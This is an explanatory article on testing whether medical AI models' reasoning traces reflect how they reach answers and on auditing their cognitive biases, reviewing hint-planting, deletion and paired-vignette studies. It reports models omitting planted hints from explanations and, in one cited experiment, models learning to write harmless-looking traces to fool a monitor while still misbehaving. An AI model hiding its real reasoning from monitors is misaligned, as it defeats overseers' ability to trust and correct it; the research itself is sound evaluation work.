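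Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should have physicians score a sample of the same responses without seeing the judge's marks, and should report kappa for each part of the rubric. The sample needs some well-written notes with bad reasoning, such as the one that argued for pneumonia. Using R-IDEA alone, the physicians and the judge could both give that note 8, and their agreement would not show whether the judge can spot a bad argument. To test that, the evaluator has to add an item on whether each stated reason is true and supports the diagnosis, then compare the judge's answers with the physicians'.

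## Does an AI's stated reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A medical note can give sound reasons for a diagnosis without showing how its writer reached it. Psychologists have spent decades working out when to trust people's accounts of their own thinking, and some of their methods also work on language models.

### What people can report about their thinking

In the 1980s the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that speech is good evidence of thought when people say what is going through their minds as they work on a problem, or recall it immediately afterwards, without explaining or justifying it. A doctor who mutters "sudden, four days after surgery, clot?" is voicing thoughts she is already having. If a researcher asks her why she suspects a clot, she has to construct an argument, which may include steps that played no part in her suspicion. *Tell Us What You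 Really Think* credits this distinction with overcoming a known problem of older methods, confabulation, in which people sincerely give reasons they have made up.

Researchers build these conditions into their instructions. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, which tested a computer program that helps patients make treatment decisions, asked people to talk as if to themselves and not to explain anything. An interviewer stepped in only after ten seconds of silence. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* cites evidence that people who think aloud are as accurate as people who work silently.

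To analyse a recording, researchers transcribe it, divide it into short segments and label each one. A doctor's thoughts about the woman with the knee operation might produce this:

| What the doctor says | Label |
|---|---|
| "Suddenly breathless, four days after a knee operation." | Selects findings |
| "Could be a clot." | Proposes a diagnosis |
| "No fever, so pneumonia's less likely." | Weighs evidence |
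| "I want a scan." | Plans |

A second researcher labels the same segments independently, and the two measure their agreement, often with kappa. The labels depend on the study. *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning* sorted experts' thinking on each exam question into fast recognition, slow analysis, a mixture of the two, or guessing. A transcript from the doctor whose rule is "surgery means clot" would go straight from the operation to the scan, with no segment that weighs evidence. This would give researchers reason to suspect that he hadn't weighed any, although he may have checked for fever without saying so.

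Researchers can ask people to report their thoughts during a task (a concurrent report) or afterwards (a retrospective report). Concurrent reports are generally more reliable, according to *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, because people may later forget or alter steps. But talking can interfere with fast recognition, so the experts in the study of exam questions reported their thoughts only after answering. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, trainee doctors gave both kinds of report about patients they were treating. Some of the retrospective reports included phrases such as "it is probably because I thought", which suggests that the speaker was working out a reason rather than remembering one.

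Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 how wrong people's accounts of their own reasoning can be. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory of what would cause it, much as an onlooker would.

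These two lines of work conflict less than they seem to. The shoppers were asked afterward to explain their choices, and they had never noticed the influence in question, so Ericsson and Simon would not have expected a reliable answer. A doctor who thinks aloud may report the diagnoses she considered well without realizing that yesterday's patient brought one of them to mind.

### Asking follow-up questions

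Oral examiners can check a stated reason by changing the case. Suppose a candidate diagnoses embolism and cites the sudden onset as the reason. The examiner asks, "What if the breathlessness had come on over a week?" If the candidate would be just as sure of embolism, they probably weren't relying on the onset. The examiner can compare this new judgement with the candidate's explanation, while asking "why?" would only have produced another explanation. Improvised questions make the test harder for some candidates than others, so in a structured oral exam the examiners agree on the cases and the main follow-ups in advance.

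Simulated consultations are a step towards examining language models in this way. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models question a simulated patient and order tests for up to 15 turns. The models reached the right diagnosis in 48% to 73% of cases. An AI judge then used principles from medical students' practical exams to score the dialogues on seven qualities, including whether the model justified its tests and acknowledged doubt. But the "examiner" in ClinDEF is a program that returns test results, and it never changes a finding or asks the model to defend its diagnosis.

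Like the shoppers, a model can give a wrong account of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved sums such as 36 + 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

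An examiner would therefore learn more by asking "what if?" here too. A challenge such as "Are you sure it isn't pneumonia?" is risky because it suggests an answer, and models often adopt suggested answers. It would be safer to give the model the changed case in a new session, without mentioning its first diagnosis.

### How a reasoning trace differs from a think-aloud record

A model generates its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace looks like a concurrent report, while the explanation in the final response is closer to a retrospective one. But this order doesn't prove that the trace led to the answer. A model may be able to predict the answer from the question alone and then write reasoning that leads up to it.

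The biggest difference between a model's trace and a doctor's spoken reasoning is that the trace can help produce the answer. A doctor can go on thinking without talking, but a language model generates each word from all the text so far. Once it has written "no fever, so pneumonia is less likely", that sentence is part of the input for everything that follows. On a hard problem, a model may need its written steps as a person needs paper for long multiplication. A trace that the model uses in this way could be better evidence of reasoning than anything a person says aloud.

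Training also shapes traces, in a way that has no close parallel in think-aloud studies. Medical schools teach students how to present a case, but researchers don't reward participants for having the right thoughts. Developers reward models for correct answers, which also changes the traces, though it isn't clear whether it makes them more or less faithful. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found that models trained this way depended more on their written steps than other models did, but they also cite a study in which such training made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful. Rewarding the trace itself is riskier. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the traces, and the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

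Finally, a researcher who runs a think-aloud study has the whole recording, but a hospital that uses a leading AI model usually doesn't have the whole trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that the companies behind these models withhold the full trace. Users get the final response and sometimes a summary of the trace, which they can't compare with the original.

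### Planting a wrong answer

In the most common test of faithfulness, which resembles the stocking experiment, researchers add something to a question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" when B was wrong. GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from about 90% without a hint to between 13% and 26%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, and the other two never did. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

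In this test, the models wrote two- to four-sentence explanations on request, which were not their full traces. A program searched these explanations for phrases such as "the hint suggests", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements of the hint. A line that states the correct answer is more like an instruction from the person asking than a fact about a patient, so following it isn't quite a failure of medical reasoning. Still, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have a similar effect.

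The team also tested a less obvious influence by giving the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always B. The models then wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a similar trick cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, so some well-known results about older models may not apply to newer ones.

The first benchmark for such tests in medicine was MedOmni-45°, which Ji and colleagues published in 2025. According to Afolabi and colleagues, it has seven hint conditions and scores models on accuracy, whether they acknowledge a misleading hint, and whether they resist one. Ji and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between safety and performance, and no model did well on both.

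Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a much larger test, in which they could compare traces with responses. They used 8,627 questions and three models (GPT-5.4, gpt-oss-120b and a small version of DeepSeek-R1). To each question they added either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. All three models chose the wrong option more often after the assertion. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, compared with 21% after the invented claim. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one attributed to a patient raised it by only 4. A consultant's mistaken diagnosis in the record may therefore be more dangerous than a patient's mistaken guess.

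For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, the models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of traces but only 7% to 90% of responses. GPT-5.4 left the bare assertion out of 87% of its responses, and in 61% of those it had adopted the wrong answer. The low rates of acknowledgement that Afolabi and colleagues found therefore probably reflect what models omit from a short explanation more than what is missing from their traces.

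### Removing a reason

Another approach is to remove one of the model's stated reasons and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, and for the phrase in the question that each step relied on. They then blacked out one of those phrases and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

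So the test hid the evidence that the step had cited, rather than deleting the step from the model's reasoning, and sometimes it hid that evidence poorly. One question describes a baby boy with silver hair and repeated infections. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections. The model had lost almost no information, so there was little reason for its answer to change.

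Afolabi and colleagues also report that blacking out a phrase improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign that the stated reasons weren't the real ones. Jiang and colleagues, who call the study the closest existing solution to the problem of testing faithfulness in medicine, say it helped about as often as it harmed. Both statements rest on comparing percentages of very different totals. GPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Blacking out a phrase spoiled 5% of the right answers and rescued 31% of the wrong ones:

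92 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6 answers lost

8 × 0.31 ≈ 2.5 answers gained

The same calculation gives 9.5 lost and 2.0 gained for Claude, and 8.0 lost and 2.4 gained for Gemini. All three models lost more than they gained when the evidence was removed, as one would expect if they were using it. In the study's own accuracy figures, all three also scored lower on the blacked-out questions.

Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time from models' written reasoning to see whether the answers changed. On medical questions, the answer changed less than 2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% of the time for o4-mini, and 48% of the time for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. They conclude that much of this reasoning has no effect on the answer.

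The researchers' example suggests a different explanation. A 61-year-old man has mottled skin on his feet and failing kidneys two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. A blood test also shows a high count of eosinophils, a type of white cell. The diagnosis is cholesterol embolisation, in which fragments of fatty deposits break off and block small arteries. Claude usually keeps its answer when the researchers delete the sentence about the white cells from its reasoning. A doctor probably would too, because the catheter, the skin and the kidneys already point to the diagnosis. The model also still has the question, so it can work out the missing step again.

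Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation with a formula. If a model has k separate routes to an answer, they argue, deleting one step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. On one test, which asked whether short reviews were positive or negative, deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time. They conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality works the other way:

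share of deletions that change the answer ≤ 1/k

0.001 ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1,000

The formula allows up to 1,000 routes, and two are enough to explain the result. If a model would diagnose a clot from either the recent operation or the sudden onset alone, deleting one of them doesn't change the diagnosis, even though the model uses both.

A fairer test would remove several reasons together, or remove the decisive finding everywhere it appears. It would also include doctors, whom neither study tested. If doctors' diagnoses stay the same just as often when any one reason is removed, a low figure for a model isn't a sign that its stated reasons are misleading. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), on models that interpret medical images, warns that tests of this kind can also make the opposite mistake, counting a model as using the reasoning when it is deferring to whatever text the researcher supplies.

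### One edited question, four outcomes

Xu, Gao and colleagues' August 2026 audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, covered 14 models. They had reasoning traces for only the 11 open models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are far smaller than today's leading systems. In the main test, a program edited the question by changing the patient's age or sex, turning phrases such as "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapping words such as "acute" and "chronic". It then checked whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer was different.

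| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea people can get when they climb too fast. The answer is acetazolamide. The edited version asks about chronic mountain sickness, a different illness in which people who live at high altitude make too many red blood cells. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide again. If it had written that this is the chronic form but that acetazolamide is still the best drug on the list, it would have accounted for the edit and had a reason to keep its answer. If it had noted the change and picked another drug, the edit would have affected both the trace and the answer. If it had picked another drug while its trace still discussed the acute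 illness, a reader couldn't tell why the answer changed.

That trace is plainly wrong about the question, but 72.9% is not the rate of such mistakes. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed for 98.5% of them that the original answer was still defensible or that the question had become ambiguous. So keeping the answer was usually reasonable, and the edit often didn't need mentioning. If the woman with the knee operation were 75 instead of 58, a doctor would still suspect a clot and might not comment on her age. Xu and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each trace used the new information, instead of searching for the new word. The figure barely changed, to 74.3%, but good reasoning can also ignore a detail that makes no difference.

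The 16.6% is harder to excuse, because when an edit changed the answer, the edit was missing from the trace about 85% of the time (16.6 out of 19.5). Some of those changes were probably noise, since the models changed their answers about as often after harmless edits as after meaningful ones. One weak model, Meditron-7B, also accounts for more than a quarter of them. Even so, a reader who wanted to know what had changed a model's answer usually could not have found out from the trace.

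Xu and colleagues ran two further tests. Shortening the traces, or deleting and reordering their steps, left accuracy almost unchanged. Telling nine of the open models to answer directly, without reasoning, also typically made little difference, with a median gap of 0.4 percentage points. This helps explain the first result, because if a model can answer an exam question without writing any reasoning, damaging the reasoning won't make it fail. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean only that the trace doesn't drive the answer. They say this is a weaker claim than "unfaithful", which would mean that the trace misdescribes what drives the answer.

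Written reasoning seems to affect a model's answers more when small details change the diagnosis. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 217 pairs of related maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in details that point to different diagnoses, and the model scores only if it gets both right. It got both right in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly and in 63.6% when it reasoned first. The gap may partly reflect the model's training, which had focused on answering after reasoning.

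Even in that study, the last part of a trace often added little. In 94 cases the model failed to give a usable answer, usually because it ran out of space. The unfinished trace already stated a diagnosis in 75 of those cases, and in 67 of the 75 the model gave the same diagnosis when the researchers had it finish. The answer may therefore depend on some steps in a trace but not on a long stretch of others, so a single judgment of the whole trace is too crude.

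### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace on its own doesn't explain a model's answer. The 2026 version of their paper, first circulated in 2025, includes a survey of 1,000 papers on reasoning traces. About 22% of those papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, relied on a trace as an account of what the model had computed. Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't describe every computation. They doubt that traces can do this reliably, because a model processes many things in parallel and a trace describes one step after another.

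The main reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), argues that omitting a hint is not enough to make a trace unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out, so the trace may be incomplete without being false. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models general questions with hints. At least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful by the usual test. But in many settings, replacing those traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the "unfaithful" traces had been contributing to the answer.

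They also generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 traces about 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. It would not help a doctor much. Suppose each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 does is

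1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

and yet a doctor who reads a single trace will find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For hints in the formatting of the question, generating more traces hardly helped at all.

They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace without appearing in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medicine. They took 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had adopted a planted wrong answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace short at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish 30 times. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the planted answer. If the traces had no effect, it should have returned to its usual answers. When the planted sentence was an invented clinical claim, the model typically reached the wrong answer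 half the time once it had about a third of the trace. When the sentence was a bare assertion, the model needed nearly three-quarters. Some of that later rise may only reflect that traces tend to settle on an answer near the end.

These results support Zaman and Srivastava on one point, that a trace can influence an answer without mentioning what influenced the trace. But they also make such traces more worrying for a doctor, who would read what looked like an independent medical argument and couldn't tell that someone's wrong suggestion had steered it. What the trace omits matters more than whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete. It can safely leave out most of the computation, but not a sentence in the input whose removal would have changed the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues have the better case on what a trace must include. They also accept that a trace offers partial transparency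 if it actually affects the answer, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

Researchers who can see inside a model can study how it reaches an answer without relying on what it writes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that roughly correspond to concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning, then switched off the shared ones to see whether the answer became less likely. Some shared features that mattered to the answer did not appear in the written reasoning. The study covered five small open models and no medical questions. A hospital can't run such a test on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

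Doctors also rationalise, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons to demand more of a model. First, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often accept a model's stated reasoning unchecked. Second, training can teach a model to hide what drives its answers, even if nobody intends it. Third, researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internals but have no right to inspect a doctor's thoughts. The second reason is the most convincing, because no doctor has been through millions of rounds of adjustment that rewarded the answer whatever the reasoning. The first is weaker, since a hospital can check an AI's claims against the patient's record just as it can a doctor's.

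An incomplete trace can still help catch errors. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second language model look for answers that the planted sentences had corrupted. When it read an open model's traces, with guidance on what corrupted reasoning looks like, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When it read only the final responses, it caught at most 32%. Ordinary errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. A hospital trying this kind of monitoring would also need the full traces, which the companies that make the leading models don't provide.

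## How can cognitive biases be audited?

A hospital can look for patterns in a model's mistakes even if it can't see the model's full reasoning. Medical educators explain many such patterns in doctors as cognitive biases, which are systematic errors that come from the mental shortcuts people use to judge quickly. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Five biases come up often in writing about diagnosis.

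- Anchoring is holding to an early impression despite later evidence against it. A triage nurse writes "heart failure", and the doctor goes on treating the patient for it after the tests come back normal.
- Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives, as the doctor did whose rule was "surgery means clot".
- Availability bias is judging a diagnosis more likely because it comes easily to mind. A doctor who found a clot yesterday suspects one in today's breathless patient.
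- Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that supports a favoured diagnosis and neglecting evidence against it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia asks about cough and fever but not about recent operations.
- A framing effect occurs when the way someone presents the facts changes the decision. A patient may accept an operation that 90% of people survive but refuse one that kills 10%.

The bias categories overlap. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a 2025 guide to diagnostic reasoning, lists anchoring and premature closure as a single entry. It also uses "framing" for any subtle cue that unduly sways a diagnosis, but *CogBias* (2026) explains that psychologists usually reserve the word for logically equivalent descriptions.

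### Bias or missing knowledge?

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry made the best-known case that biases are a main source of diagnostic error. He argues that doctors reach many diagnoses by fast, automatic recognition, which usually works but is prone to bias. Deliberate analysis can catch the resulting mistakes, so he thinks doctors should learn to recognise risky situations and slow down. Reviews of past errors seem to support him. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, cite an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors that attributed only about 3% to a lack of knowledge.

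In 2017 Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University and five colleagues argued that missing knowledge explains much of what others call bias. In several experiments, doctors told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than doctors told to go as fast as they could, which suggests that hasty intuition isn't the main problem. Thinking longer also can't supply a fact the doctor never learned. If a doctor doesn't know that a patient can have a clot in the lungs without a swollen leg, thinking longer about the patient's normal calves may only make the doctor surer that there is no clot.

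Norman's group accepted that both causes probably contribute, but objected that nobody had established how often biases cause errors in practice. This is hard to establish partly because of how researchers look for biases.

### Naming the bias afterwards

One way is to review a case and name the biases in it. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether physicians can do this consistently. Thirty-seven physicians each read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a patient, and picked the biases they saw from a list. The outcome implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

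The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. The researchers had chosen cases with two equally probable diagnoses and kept the work-up the same whichever outcome followed. The physicians therefore reported more biases because they knew how the case ended, which is called hindsight bias. They also didn't agree on which biases were present, with agreement on individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044, where 1 would be perfect.

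Norman, one of the researchers, was not a neutral party, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss. The effect weakens the evidence from the 100 errors, because the investigators who reviewed them knew that every diagnosis had been wrong.

Researchers now apply the same labels to AI. For example, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) labels anchoring and premature closure in models' reasoning traces. Anyone who does this should hide the outcome from the reviewers, include cases the model got right, and report how well the reviewers agree.

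### Inducing the bias by experiment

The alternative is to create the conditions for a bias and measure what happens. For *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues recruited 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses that someone else had given for six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases quickly. Four of these resembled a case from the first round but had a different diagnosis. These are the average scores for each set of four:

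| | Look-alike cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 |
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alikes, and they gave the first-round diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it (1.44 times per resident, against 0.72). But the first-year residents did better on the look-alikes, and across both groups the two averages were almost identical, at about 1.8. The experiment shows that a recent case can mislead some doctors, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

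Later attempts gave mixed results. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed cases six hours later. Their accuracy was 56% on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 70% on cases that resembled one they hadn't. But *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used Mamede's method with 117 residents and could not induce the bias. The paper suggests that its cases had too many plausible diagnoses, which may have prompted the residents to think more analytically.

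Mamede's 2020 experiment helps connect the two sides of the debate. In it, 62 residents diagnosed look-alike cases and then took a rapid test of which findings belong to which disease. The half who knew more about the findings that separate similar diseases gave the misleading diagnosis 0.35 times on average, out of a possible four, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. Both halves spent about the same time on each case. A recent patient may suggest a wrong diagnosis to any doctor, but one who knows what distinguishes the two diseases is better able to reject it. The evidence is not strong, though, because even the less knowledgeable half made only slightly more of these errors on look-alikes than on other cases (0.97 against 0.61, p = 0.06).

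Hospital records show similar patterns. According to UCLA Health's *Physicians are likelier to test for a particular condition*, emergency doctors who had seen a patient with an embolism were about 15% likelier to test later patients for one over the next 10 days. UCLA Health also describes a study of 108,000 people with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. Doctors were less likely to test for an embolism when the reason for the visit, recorded before they saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. Yet those patients were no less likely to turn out to have one.

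### One vignette, two versions

These experiments are easier to run on a language model than on doctors. A doctor who has diagnosed a case will remember it, so researchers have to use different cases or different doctors. A model in a fresh session has no memory of earlier sessions, so an evaluator can run each vignette in two versions that differ in one feature that shouldn't matter, and compare the answers. Tests that plant a hint, such as "the correct answer is B", are an extreme form of this.

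Suppose the evaluator has 200 vignettes and adds a misleading diagnosis from a referral letter to each.

| | Right with the letter | Wrong with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong without it | 8 | 38 |

Accuracy falls from 154 out of 200 to 138, or by 8 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain such a drop. It ignores the 168 pairs in which the model was right both times or wrong both times. If the letter made no difference, the other 32 should split about evenly, with 16 getting worse and 16 getting better. The statistic measures how uneven the split is:

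(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 tries (p ≈ 0.005). An exact version of the test, which suits small numbers better, gives p = 0.007. Detecting smaller effects takes more pairs. When Adewuyi and colleagues compared two ways of getting answers from their MamaReason model on 217 pairs, 27 results improved and 14 got worse. This was a net gain of six percentage points, but the exact test gave p = 0.06.

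A model can also answer the same vignette differently each time, because its word selection is usually partly random. The evaluator should therefore run the plain version twice. If 11 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right between these identical runs, about 21 of the 32 changes in the main test could be noise, and attributing all 32 to the letter would be a mistake.

This control matters most when researchers start with the cases a model got right and count how many it then gets wrong. Random variation can only turn those right answers into wrong ones, so all of it looks like bias. In the example, 11 of the 154 right answers, or 7%, would have become wrong without any letter. Running each version ten times gives a steadier estimate for each vignette, but the sample size is still 200 rather than 2,000, because each vignette's ten runs concern the same patient.

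### When the feature carries information

A changed answer is evidence of bias only if the altered feature is irrelevant, and age and sex are often relevant. A 70-year-old man with chest pain is more likely to be having a heart attack than a 25-year-old man with the same pain, so a model that treated them alike would be making a mistake. Xu and colleagues swapped patients' ages and sexes in exam questions, but they treat the resulting differences in accuracy only as a screening signal, since a new answer can reflect bias or a reasonable reassessment.

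The referral letter is also informative. The doctor who wrote it has met the patient and is often right, so a sensible reader gives it some weight, and a test that contains only wrong letters penalises the model for doing so. The evaluator should also try letters with the right diagnosis. Suppose those raise accuracy by 6 points, the wrong ones lower it by 8, and 80% of real referral diagnoses are right:

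0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = +3.2 points

A model that followed letters this much would do better overall than one that ignored them. The evaluator could still object that it follows them too readily when the patient's findings clearly contradict the letter.

### What paired tests have found in models

An early test of this kind was BiasMedQA, which Schmidgall and colleagues published in 2024. They added text to medical exam questions to trigger particular biases. According to Braitsch and colleagues, accuracy fell by amounts that varied between model families. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark of simulated consultations, cites earlier work in which bias-inducing prompts cut accuracy by up to 26%, and describes the biases in that work as quite simple. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

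In *HIVMedQA* (2025), researchers rewrote questions about HIV care to mention a recent case, suggest a frequent diagnosis or favor leaving things as they were. Several models scored lower on the rewritten questions. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* used a better control, testing six models on 1,273 exam cases in three formats: single questions, an ordinary simulated conversation, and a conversation with a patient who showed a cognitive bias. Each model's accuracy differed by no more than 6 points between the first two formats but fell markedly with the biased patient, so conversation alone didn't cause the drop. But if the biased patients also left out or distorted symptoms, some of the drop would reflect worse information, which would have made a doctor less accurate too.

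*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 open models by keeping the clinical facts fixed and changing how the patient's story was told. In one dementia case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease when the story was told in a clinical voice. When the voice reflected the patient's culture, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Larger models were more accurate but showed no sign of being less affected by the voice.

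Only a few studies compare models with physicians directly. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) tested ChatGPT on the cases from five earlier experiments with 265 residents. In three of the experiments, the misleading material was part of the vignette, such as a distracting detail or a description of an aggressive patient. This material lowered the residents' accuracy by 12 percentage points, GPT-4's by 21 and GPT-3.5's by 9. In the two availability experiments, the misleading material came before the vignette. The residents' accuracy fell by 15 points, while GPT-4's didn't change.

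The contrast between GPT-4 and the residents on availability bias is weaker than it looks. The residents' scores from the 2010 experiment cover only the 18 second-years, who showed the bias, and leave out the first-years, who did better on look-alike cases. GPT-4 also faced only four look-alike cases and four others from that experiment. It got 75% right in each set, so one different answer would have changed its score on a set by 25 percentage points.

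Some of the distracting details were also informative. In one vignette, a patient with stomach cancer had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, and some residents diagnosed an ulcer. These painkillers cause ulcers, so a doctor or a model should raise the probability of one. The mistake is raising it so far that it outweighs the signs of cancer, and a right-or-wrong score can't measure how far anyone raised it.

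### Cases in which the answer should change

A model that ignored every new detail would pass all of these tests, because a model passes them by keeping its answer. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. Its 217 pairs of cases, the same ones as in the MamaReason study, cover 371 conditions. A small clinical team wrote each case as the patient or parent might tell it, then changed as few details as possible, such as a symptom, its timing or a risk factor, to make a different diagnosis correct.

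The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, starts from the pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs with the original right and the changed case wrong / all pairs with the original right

| Model | Original case right (%) | Both right (%) | Bias Trap Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 60.8 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
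| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 27.2 | 50.4 |

Even the two best models failed a quarter of the changed cases after getting the original right. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 had similar scores on the original questions but performed very differently once the details changed, as two models also did in the "None of the other answers" test.

The name of the measure claims more than the numbers support. Adewuyi and colleagues are interested in fixation, in which a model gives the original diagnosis again although the details have changed. But the Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer to the changed case. Their detailed counts for GPT-4o, which had reference material and special instructions to help it, allow a rough check:

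changed case wrong when the original was right: 60 / 167 = 36%

changed case wrong when the original was wrong: 18 / 50 = 36%

GPT-4o failed the changed cases equally often whether it had diagnosed the original correctly or not. If it often got stuck on the original diagnosis, one would expect more failures after a correct original answer. Fixation could still be present, because difficult diseases tend to produce wrong answers on both cases in a pair, which would raise the failure rate after a wrong original answer. But GPT-4o may have failed the changed cases simply because they are harder. Counting how many of the 60 wrong answers repeated the original diagnosis would settle which explanation is right.

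Because the model receives the two cases separately, it also has no first impression to hold on to. Some pairs differ in several findings, as Adewuyi and colleagues note in the MamaReason paper, so a failure doesn't always reveal which detail the model missed. MamaBench is still needed alongside the referral-letter test, because a model can score well on both only by distinguishing details that matter from those that don't.

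### Do instructions to avoid bias work?

Teaching doctors about biases has had little measurable effect. Norman's group found three studies that taught students or residents to recognise specific biases and then checked their diagnoses, and none showed an improvement. But *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a quasi-experiment in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a control group on five cases designed to trigger those biases. The groups may have differed from the start. UCSF describes the gains from workplace tools such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs as modest at best.

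Reviewing the findings seems to help more. In the last phase of the 2010 experiment, the residents diagnosed the look-alike cases again using a structured review of the evidence. The second-years' average rose from 1.55 to 2.03 and the first-years' from 2.03 to 2.31, though the extra time from a second look may explain part of the gain. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* also cites a dengue fever experiment in which reflection did not always correct the error.

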